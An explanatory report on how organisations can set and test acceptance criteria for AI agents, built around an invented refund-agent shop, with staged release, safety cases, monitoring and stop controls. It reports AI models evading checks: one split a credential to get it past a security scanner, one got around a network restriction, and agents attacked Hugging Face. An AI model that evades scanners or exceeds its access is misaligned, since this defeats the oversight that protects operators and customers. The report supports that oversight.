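Irreversible actions need a stricter threshold for a similar reason. If the shop holds refunds for a day and staff cancel half of the mistaken ones, it can accept twice as many mistaken refunds for the same loss. But staff can't undo a leak after a customer has read the message. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing something like the graded certification used for aircraft and cars.

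US aviation guidance uses such grades. Besides its limit on catastrophic failures, it allows about one hazardous failure per 10 million flight hours and one major failure per 100,000. A shop could similarly set one limit for wrong payments it can recover, a stricter one for those it can't, and the strictest for leaks. A single limit for all errors would be either too loose for leaks or too strict for small mistakes.

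### When nobody has measured human error

The shop can set the floor at 1 in 10,000 only if it knows how often its clerks leak data. A real shop probably wouldn't know, because a clerk who pastes the wrong address into an email may never notice. By Kalra and Paddock's method, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 recorded events. At one leak in 10,000 requests, the shop would need perfect records of about 960,000 requests, which would take more than two and a half years to collect.

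Poor records of human errors can make a better agent look worse. Suppose the clerks leak data three times in 10,000 requests, but the shop finds out about only one leak. An agent that leaks twice in 10,000, with every leak logged, would fail the floor even though it exposes a third fewer customers. A vendor could also justify a careless agent by claiming that clerks make far more errors than anyone has recorded.

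For ordinary errors, the shop can fix this by having the same reviewers check a sample of past decisions by clerks and by the agent, without knowing who made each one. This won't work for rare leaks, because finding none in 3,000 of the clerks' decisions would show only that their leak rate is below 1 in 1,000, which is too imprecise to set a minimum standard.

The shop would then do better to set a fixed maximum based on how much harm it is prepared to explain to customers. If it accepts at most one leak a month, the limit is 1 in 30,000 requests. A fixed maximum is also an option for new work, such as reading every supplier's contract overnight, which has no human record to match.

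## How should an agent move from trial to production?

Once the shop has chosen a threshold, such as one data leak in 10,000 requests, it has to test whether its refund agent meets that threshold. The most realistic test is to let the agent serve customers, but its failures could harm them. The shop can reduce this risk by releasing the agent in stages and requiring more evidence each time it gives the agent more power to do harm.

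### The five stages

The conditions in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Stage | Enter when | Can reveal | Can't reveal | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests on past cases | The criteria are in writing and the test system has no link to live ones | Wrong decisions, common leaks, attempts to exceed authority | How the agent handles new kinds of request | The agent fails: fix it and start again |
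| 2. Shadow trial on all requests | The agent beats the clerks on past cases and attempts nothing prohibited | Errors on current requests, including leaks in draft replies | Anything that happens only after the agent acts | A draft contains a leak, or the agent attempts a prohibited action |
| 3. Real work on 5% of requests | 30,000 drafts contain no leak, and staff have checked the limits and the stop control | Payment faults, customers' reactions | Rare harms, seasonal changes | The agent leaks data, or makes more ordinary errors than the clerks |
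| 4. Real work on 50%, under a daily cap | 30 days at 5% pass without a leak | Less common faults, and whether clerks can handle the cases the agent passes on | Very rare harms, slow-growing fraud | As in stage 3, or the clerks fall behind |
| 5. Full use | The agent has handled 30,000 real requests within the leak limit | Long-term changes | Harms too rare to have occurred yet | Leaks clearly exceed the clerks' rate, or someone changes the agent |

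In a shadow trial, the agent proposes a decision and a reply for each new request while clerks do the work. The shop gets 1,000 comparisons a day, or 30,000 in 30 days. By the rule of three, 30,000 drafts without a leak are enough to show a leak rate below 1 in 10,000.

In a shadow trial, none of the agent's actions take effect, so the trial misses failures that arise only from acting. Suppose the payment system fails to confirm one refund in 500, and the agent responds by paying it again. In full use, at 300 refunds a day, this would cause about four double refunds a week. The shadow trial would show none, even across 9,000 proposed refunds.

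Conversations cause a similar problem. When a request requires a question to the customer, the customer answers the clerk's question and never sees the agent's. If 30% of requests are like this, the trial shows only how the agent would have started those 9,000 conversations. The other 21,000 requests can show at best that the leak rate is below 1 in 7,000, and only for requests the agent settles in one reply. The shop would need about 43 days to collect 30,000 complete comparisons.

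At 5% of traffic, the agent handles 50 real requests a day, so handling 30,000 would take 600 days. The vendor would probably replace the model long before then. This stage is better for finding fairly common faults that a shadow trial can't reveal. In 30 days the agent would make about 450 payments, so the shop would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one double refund.

Giving the agent a small share of requests also limits the damage a fault does before anyone notices it. If the agent leaks data once in 1,000 requests and the shop learns of the first leak from a complaint ten days later, about ten more leaks will have happened by then if the agent handles every request, compared with an expected 0.5 if it handles 5% of them. Clerks shouldn't choose which requests the agent gets, because they may pick easy ones and make it look better than it is.

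After 30 days at 5% and 57 days at 50%, the agent will have handled 30,000 real requests, in 87 days instead of 600.

Before each stage starts, the shop should write down its conditions for going back, while nobody has a good result to protect. For ordinary errors in stage 3, it could set the limit at 45 in 1,500 requests, which matches the clerks' error rate of 3%. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would almost never exceed this limit, while one with a true rate of 4% would exceed it about 97% of the time.

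The rule for leaks has to change once the agent is in full use. An agent as good as the clerks leaks about once every ten days, so if every leak led to a new 30-day shadow trial, it would spend three quarters of its time in trials. The shop should still stop the agent and investigate after each leak, but it could send the agent back to an earlier stage only after, say, seven leaks in 30 days. An agent that matched the clerks would have seven or more leaks in only about 3% of 30-day periods.

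### A staged release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use revealed failures that tests had missed. The company allowed monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a barrier, but this one often looked for a way around it. For example, it split a credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

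OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, so it restored limited access. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

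OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the system around it. The shop's stages follow the same pattern. During the shadow trial, the agent's mistakes can't harm customers, however badly it behaves. In full use, customers' safety depends on the agent's behaviour and the limits the shop sets.

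### When the shop can't measure a rare harm before release

Sometimes an organisation can't run enough trials. If the shop has time for only a three-day shadow trial, 3,000 drafts without a leak would not rule out a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the clerks' rate. The shop then has three options.

The shop can tighten the agent's limits, for instance by hiding addresses and phone numbers from it, until leaks do so little damage that the shop could accept how often they happen. This is usually the best option because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving well or on anyone paying attention.

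If the agent needs the hidden data, the shop can require approval only for the risky step. Suppose the agent answers 900 requests a day with fixed templates and writes its own text for the other 100. At 20 seconds each, a clerk could review those 100 replies in about 33 minutes a day. She would still have to catch at least nine in ten leaks to bring the leak rate down to the clerks' level.

The third option is not to release the agent for that work, which is right when even one failure would be unacceptable and neither limits nor approval can reliably prevent it. The decision can cover just part of the job. If gift orders, which contain a recipient's address, make up 5% of requests, the shop could keep one clerk to handle them all.

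Releasing the agent anyway as a pilot isn't a fourth option, because it would expose real customers to the same kind of leak, and a short pilot is unlikely to measure it.

### The safety case

Whoever approves the next stage needs to see why the evidence is good enough. Many safety-critical industries use a document called a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why they consider the models safe enough. Companies that build on those models can use the same format.

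Here is a short one for moving the refund agent from its shadow trial to 5% of requests, supposing that the trial went well.

| Part | Refund agent (invented results) |
|---|---|
| Claim | For 30 days, this version of the agent can handle 5% of refund requests without leaking data more often than the clerks, and the shop can bear the cost if it fails |
| Argument | The agent decides claims more accurately than the clerks. It rarely leaks data. If it fails anyway, limits keep the loss small and staff can stop it quickly |
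| Evidence | Ordinary errors on 2% of requests, against 3% for the clerks. No leaks in 30,000 drafts. No prohibited attempts in 300 staged temptations. Successful tests of the record restriction, the $1,500 daily payment cap and the stop control on the live system |
| Known gaps | No evidence about failed payments or later stages of a conversation. No holiday requests. The agent may have recognised the staged tests, and reviewers may have missed leaks in drafts |
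| Decision | The head of customer service approves the claim for 30 days, or until someone changes the agent |

The argument connects each piece of evidence to a conclusion, so if an engineer finds that the record restriction doesn't work, a reader can see that the shop has lost its reason for expecting small losses, even though the error rate is still 2%. The claim covers only 5% of requests because of the gaps. After 30 days of real conversations and payments, the shop can fill the first gap with evidence and write a new case for covering 50%.

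Safety cases for AI are less mature than those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In 2024, AISI warned people not to expect high confidence from early sketches of them. It added that the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments, however well organised the document was. The shop's case has this weakness too, since its conclusion about leaks is only as good as its evidence that reviewers would have noticed one.

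### Can a safety case justify a decision already taken?

A team can write a safety case after it has already decided to release its agent. It can choose favourable tests, list only harmless gaps and call the result "acceptable" without having said beforehand what would be unacceptable. A long, well-organised document may then persuade a busy manager more than it should.

Release deadlines can put pressure on developers to rush testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes emails from two OpenAI employees who worried that the company wasn't monitoring models properly during tests. Executives told them the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and recognises that it needs to move faster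 on security.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 after that year's incidents, says structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

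*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, details the procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines, which is the part most useful to other organisations. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected training if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case.

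A veto helps most when reviewers think independently. If three reviewers judge a bad case separately and each has a 30% chance of rejecting it, at least one will reject it about 66% of the time. If they all feel the same pressure to meet a deadline, the figure could be close to 30%. A dissenting report is probably more valuable than a third signature because it gives reviewers information that the people who wrote the case had a reason to leave out.

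Outsiders can also check the claims. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work will complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind those findings.

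A safety case can still be biased, but its written claims give critics something specific to disprove, which a manager's unexplained confidence doesn't. The shop can make bias less likely by setting its thresholds before the trial and asking a clerk who doubts the agent to write up the objections.

### Can a single score replace the argument?

A readiness score takes less work than a safety case. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes one called the ProofAgent Index. It rates a deployment from 0 to 100 in four areas:

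- evaluation, or how the agent behaves in tests
- context, meaning the quality of its instructions, information and tool descriptions
- compliance with laws and internal rules
- governance, such as ownership, monitoring and the ability to undo a release.

By default, the index is the geometric mean of the four scores (the fourth root of their product), which a single weak score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. An agent with scores of 96, 90, 88 and 20 has an ordinary average of 73.5 but a geometric mean of about 62. An agent needs at least 65 for "ready with caveats" and 85 for "ready". Some faults, including a critical safety failure, cap the index at 64, so an agent with one of them can't qualify for either rating, however high its other scores are.

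Bousetouane calls the cut-offs of 65 and 85 "default experimental policy values" and gives no reason for choosing them. They don't correspond to a rate of harm. An agent with a score of 85 could leak data once in 100 requests or once in a million, so the shop couldn't use the score to decide whether the agent meets its floor.

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, covering every combination of three older Llama models, two industries, and a weak or strong setup. He computed each score from 25 conversational turns containing traps, then used ten turns with different traps to decide whether the configuration passed. Four passed and eight failed. The passing configuration had the higher score in 98% of pass-fail pairs, counting a tie as half. The three configurations rated "ready" all passed, but two of the three rated "ready with caveats" failed.

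This validation is weak because the same tool produced the traps for both the scores and the outcomes, and the study includes no results from real use. An agent that passes all ten independent turns could still have a failure rate of about 26%.

The published scores also conflict with the paper's main claim. In the paper's table, the evaluation score alone perfectly separates the configurations that passed, which all scored at least 96, from those that failed, which all scored about 52 or less. Yet Bousetouane reports that this score alone ranks the configurations correctly only 80% of the time, which makes the other areas seem to add a lot. Bousetouane also credits the cap with a small improvement, but the scores in the table are identical with and without it.

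Bousetouane discloses working for the company that develops the index and the tool that calculates it. The results may still be right, but this affiliation is a good reason to wait for someone else to reproduce them on agents in real use.

In a larger set of 10,000 test turns, the strong setup reduced the mid-sized model's failure rate from about 50% to 0.5%, while replacing that model with the strongest one made almost no difference. The strong setup combined better instructions, tools and safeguards, so the study can't show which of them helped. But it suggests that an agent can become much better or worse without any change to its model.

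### Changes that reopen approval

An approval covers a deployment as the shop tested it. Hsu and colleagues divide changes into those that void an approval, those that require some new tests, and those that don't affect it. The shop could apply these categories as follows.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any part of the agent's behaviour may differ | Every stage, though a good result on past cases might justify a shorter trial |
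| New tool | The agent can take new actions or combine old ones differently | Tests of authority, then a small share of real work |
| New permission | A failure can do more damage | Checks of the limits, and a new estimate of the worst case |
| New task | Past requests didn't resemble it | Every stage, for that task only |
| New owner | The new owner may not know the gaps or how to stop the agent | A review of the safety case and a stop drill, with no new tests of the agent |

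Under the draft by Hsu and colleagues, if an agent gets past a limit that a company's platform is supposed to enforce, every approval that relies on that limit also becomes void.

One objection is that repeated approval discourages useful updates, including security fixes. If the vendor releases a version every two months and each takes four months to approve, the shop will never catch up. It can partly avoid this by running the new version in a shadow trial while the approved one keeps working, as long as the vendor still offers the old version. For an urgent fix, it could test the affected part first and release the new version under tighter limits. A spelling correction on the approval screen needs no new tests.

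Organisations also need fixed expiry dates because they don't notice every change. A vendor may alter a model without announcing it, fraudsters may learn how the agent behaves, and customers may start asking about products that didn't exist during the trial. Practitioners quoted in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) name drift, a gradual change in data or behaviour, as a cause of significant errors. An expiry date, which Hsu and colleagues also require, makes the shop review the agent again even if nobody has reported a change.

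Suppose an unannounced update raises the leak rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which adds $4,500 a day to the shop's expected losses. If nobody notices and the update is equally likely to arrive on any day, a 90-day approval leaves the fault in place for 45 days on average, which costs about $200,000. A 30-day approval cuts this to about $67,500. But expiry helps only if renewal includes new tests of the live agent, since a manager who just signs the old document again won't find the fault.

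### Monitoring and stopping the agent

The shop needs to notice a failure that happens between approvals and stop the agent before it does much more damage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports how OpenAI said in August 2026 that it monitors certain internal work. Automated systems inspect the model's activity and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

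An hour would be too slow for some faults at the shop. If the agent showed every customer someone else's record, it would cause about 42 leaks in that time, costing around $208,000. Software should therefore stop the agent when it detects another customer's data in a reply, and a person can investigate afterwards.

Most automatic stops would be false alarms. If the detector catches every leak but wrongly flags one request in 1,000, and the agent leaks once in 10,000 requests, only one alarm in 11 is real. Staff may start dismissing alarms without checking them. The shop could make false alarms less disruptive by holding only the suspicious reply after the first alarm and stopping the agent after a second within an hour.

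Any clerk on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Suppose an unnecessary one-hour stop costs $500 in extra clerks and delays, while an agent that leaks on every request would cause a loss of $208,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of such a leak is more than about 1 in 400. Restarting should require both the agent's owner and someone who has checked the cause.

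The stop control shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The shop can withdraw the agent's access to the payment system and its email account, which works even if the agent ignores instructions. OpenAI built a central control of this kind into the systems that run its models. It halts further output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice the problem, which is likely to be much longer.

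The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also recommends drills and a policy that sets out in advance how to respond to particular situations. A drill at the shop might show that stopping the agent leaves half-finished refunds in the queue, or that the only person with the right password is on holiday.

### Before the agent resumes

Restarting an agent after an incident can cause the same incident again. One of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend is to verify and strengthen containment before activity resumes. The shop has the same reason to do this as a company that trains AI models.

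Suppose the refund agent opened the staff payroll file. The shop should first save the logs, then find out how the agent got in and close that gap. It should also look for similar gaps, because an agent that found one unlocked file may find another. It should replace any passwords the agent saw, and check whether the agent changed any permissions or scheduled any tasks that would remain in effect after it was stopped.

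Engineers can then recreate the situation on a disconnected copy of the system with the repair in place. If the agent doesn't try to open the payroll file in about 30 replays, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, that it still tries 10% of the time. They should also test the repaired limit directly by trying to open the file with the agent's login.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network restriction in September 2026. After the Hugging Face breach in July, the company had assessed each piece of paused work before letting it resume. The shop could likewise restart its agent one task at a time, beginning with lost-parcel claims at 5% of traffic, and leave gift orders with the clerks until the agent has worked for a month without trying to open a file it doesn't need.

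## Who should set the acceptance criteria?

So far the shop has chosen its own criteria for the refund agent, including a limit of one data leak per 10,000 requests. But the shop keeps the savings from the agent, while customers suffer much of the harm when it leaks their data, so customers could reasonably ask for a say in the criteria. The vendor could ask for a say too, because it knows the model better than the shop does.

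### Three separate questions

Anyone who sets a criterion has to answer three questions, which call for different kinds of knowledge and authority.

| Question | For the refund agent | What answering it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms are tolerable, and how often? | Is one leak in 10,000 requests acceptable? | A right to speak for the people who could be hurt |
| What evidence would show that they are rare enough? | Are 30,000 drafts without a leak sufficient? | Knowledge of statistics, security and AI models |
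| Is the benefit worth the remaining risk? | Is it worth saving $300 a day on ordinary errors? | Knowledge of the business, and responsibility for its results |

A statistician can work out how many requests the shop must test, but her training doesn't entitle her to decide how many customers' addresses may leak. The customers have a better claim to make that decision, but few could tell whether the test was sound. The shop knows best what the agent saves.

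The questions overlap in places. A test with 95% confidence passes one in 20 agents that leak at exactly the limit. A test with 99% confidence would pass only one in 100, but it would take about 46,000 clean requests instead of 30,000. The confidence level determines how much risk of a wrong approval customers bear, so whoever sets the limit should also set the confidence level. The harm people will tolerate also depends on the benefit. They may accept more leaks from an agent that spots cancers than from one that speeds up refunds, so any public limit has to be for a specific use.

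### The developer

A developer knows how it trained its model, which tests the model failed and what went wrong for other customers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues for using this knowledge. It supports the approach of California's SB 53, a 2025 law under which companies that build the most advanced models design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The report argues that because AI changes so quickly, premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could expose people to serious risks. It discloses that one of its 13 authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

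The main objection to developers setting the criteria is that they earn money when their products pass. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), with Consumer Reports and other organisations, wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Developers do have something to lose from a bad product. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But a lawsuit may come long after the sale, and many harms never lead to one.

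A developer also knows little about each customer's setup. The refund agent's vendor can't tell whether the shop has restricted the agent's access to customer records, so it can't say how much damage a failure would do.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but the manufacturer pays them.

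Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software used one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

During development, Boeing had raised the amount MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. Some of the FAA engineers reviewing the plane didn't know this. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic, and that Boeing hadn't told the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work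 reported undue pressure.

The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

Congress kept the system of delegation but changed its rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who works on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with employees who work on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

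An AI vendor can make the same kind of assumption about people, for example that clerks will catch 90% of leaks. Whoever approves the agent should test that figure instead of trusting the vendor. The Boeing case also suggests that a maker can safely help test its own product only if someone else chooses the reviewers and protects them when they find a problem.

### The organisation using the agent

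The shop controls the agent's tools and permissions, which largely determine the harm it can do. It is also the only party that can weigh the benefit against other uses of the same money. The World Economic Forum's guide recommends dividing the decision within an organisation. The deployment owner would define what the agent is for and answer for its results, experts in the work would define acceptable performance, and the risk, compliance and legal teams would approve the delegation. Under this division, a manager whose bonus depends on the savings does not also choose the leak limit.

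All these people still work for the shop, though, and the shop doesn't bear the full cost of a leak. The $5,000 in the example is the shop's own loss. If each leak also costs the affected customer $10,000 that the shop never pays, the leak rate above which the agent is more expensive than the clerks falls from 1.6 to 1.2 per 10,000 requests. A shop that counted only its own costs could therefore accept about 15 more leaks a year than one that also counted its customers' costs.

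People outside the team that set up an agent have little means of checking the team's choice of acceptance criteria. Hsu and colleagues point out that customers, business partners and even a company's own board currently depend on that team's judgement and self-description.

### The people affected

Customers know things about leaks that the shop may not. A customer hiding from a violent former partner knows that a leaked address could endanger her life, however much harm the average leak does. Clerks are affected too, since the agent may replace them or leave them with only the hardest claims.

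People who face a risk they didn't choose have a strong claim to help decide how large it may be, but they are hard to consult. Most customers have little reason to spend an evening discussing leak rates, and those who take part may be unusually worried about privacy. If they demanded no leaks, neither the agent nor the clerks could meet the standard. A consumer group can represent customers, but they don't elect it.

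Public bodies can also consult the public without giving it much influence. California's SB 813, a law on independent AI verifiers, requires a state agency to hold working groups that help identify standards. According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate".

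### Insurers

Insurers have set safety standards before. In the 19th century, American insurers inspected steam boilers before covering them, and in the 1890s they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. An insurer covering 100 shops like this one would see 3 million requests a month. At the clerks' leak rate, these would include about 300 leaks, enough for the insurer to learn which setups are riskier and charge their owners more. Insurers have an incentive to estimate the risk accurately because they lose money if they underestimate it.

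But agents built on the same model can all fail at once. If a fault made every agent show each customer someone else's record, the 100 shops would lose $500 million in a day. An insurer can protect itself from such a loss by capping its payouts or refusing to cover AI, but neither makes the agents safer.

Some insurers already exclude AI from coverage. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk has allowed American insurers to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies and a 978% increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That increase is weak evidence about agents because it starts from a low base and may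 include many copyright disputes.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when assessed but only 85% later, the customer might have a claim. An agent that had leaked data at the same high rate from the start wouldn't qualify, because its performance wouldn't have declined. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for agents to a standard that requires repeated testing.

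There is little public evidence yet that any of these conditions reduce harm. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent harms that don't lead to claims, such as when a stranger sees a customer's address and she never finds out.

### Independent assessors

An independent assessor tests many agents and has no stake in selling them, so it may be the best party to judge what counts as evidence. It has less claim to decide how much harm is acceptable.

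An outside assessor's independence can be fragile if the company being tested pays for the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies in order to keep working with them. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An investigator would find it hard to do such work without the company's help, though the credits don't show that METR softened its findings.

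A company can also get a favourable result without putting pressure on anyone. An agent that leaks exactly as often as the clerks has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 requests. If its vendor hires five assessors to run separate tests, the chance that at least one passes the agent is about 23%. The vendor could then publish the favourable report and withhold the others.

California's new laws address the more obvious conflicts of interest. SB 813 lets state-recognised verifiers charge market rates, but their payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. It also bars them from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.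 Neither law removes an assessor's wish to be hired again. A panel advising California's governor has therefore suggested that state officials consider assigning assessors to companies, which would also stop vendors from shopping around for an assessor.

### Sector regulators and legislators

A sector regulator can compare failures across many companies and demand records that a customer would never see. US bank regulators have been asking banks how they limit their AI agents, monitor and approve the agents' actions, and shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times.

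Regulators can be slow to turn such questions into rules. In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of statistical models with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that examiners won't criticise a bank for failing to comply. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion makes it harder for regulators to compare agents across banks. They warn that if a serious accident happens before a shared framework exists, regulators may respond with crude rules that block useful agents.

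In November the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners that does cover agents. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners should look mainly at the consequences of a system's actions, its autonomy and the quality of human oversight. For example, an agent that can start customer transactions may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework creates no new requirements, so banks still choose their own limits. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

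This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it may leave examiners with little power to stop a careless bank. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for blocking a useful agent.

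Legislators know less about AI than the other parties, but voters can remove them, so they have the best claim to decide what harm is tolerable. They can also set criteria that need little technical knowledge. California's AB 1609 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to let users of their customer service chatbots ask for a person. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) says companies must make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes during business hours. The shop pays out about $4.4 million a year in refunds, so its revenue is probably below the law's threshold.

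Rules like this can be hard to define, even though they are easy to check. Another California law, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Business groups objected that its definitions were too broad, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company might also comply with such a rule by having a manager click "approve" without reading the case.

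### Who decides now

As of early December 2026, companies still set most of the limits on how much harm an agent may do. Laws and agreements mainly specify who has to write down those limits and who checks them.

| Rule or agreement | Who sets the criteria | Who checks | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | Legislators set duties; companies set most error limits | Usually the provider itself | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
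| US bank guidance and OCC framework | Banks | Bank examiners | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers, within duties set by the state | Independent auditors | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers propose tests; nobody sets a limit on harm | Auditors registered or recognised by the state | No, though auditors must follow them |
| White House accord | The companies | Outside auditors they hire | No |
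| Embedded evaluators | The companies | Outsiders they admit | No |

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, a provider must design the system so that people can understand and override its output and stop the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, but the act doesn't specify how many errors those people have to catch. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the act, so the shop would mainly have to tell customers they are dealing with AI.

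In the United States, the strictest new duties fall on developers of advanced models. Tam's November 2026 overview, *United States*, notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and that several federal bills would require audits but have not yet become law.

California's SB 813 has changed considerably on the question of who decides. The first version, in 2025, would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A later version would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators removed the commission from the bill in August 2026. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the change.

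Under the version that became law, would-be verifiers propose their own tests and the state decides whether they are qualified. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. BSA still opposed the bill, partly because it fears courts will hold the lack of an audit against companies, making a voluntary audit hard to refuse. It also says the law doesn't explain how a standard becomes identified. The governor has since ordered the agency to publish its requirements for verifiers by May 2027, and auditors must register from 2029.

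The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also relies on outsiders more to check compliance than to set the criteria. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own standards, but the company can avoid this by setting weaker standards.

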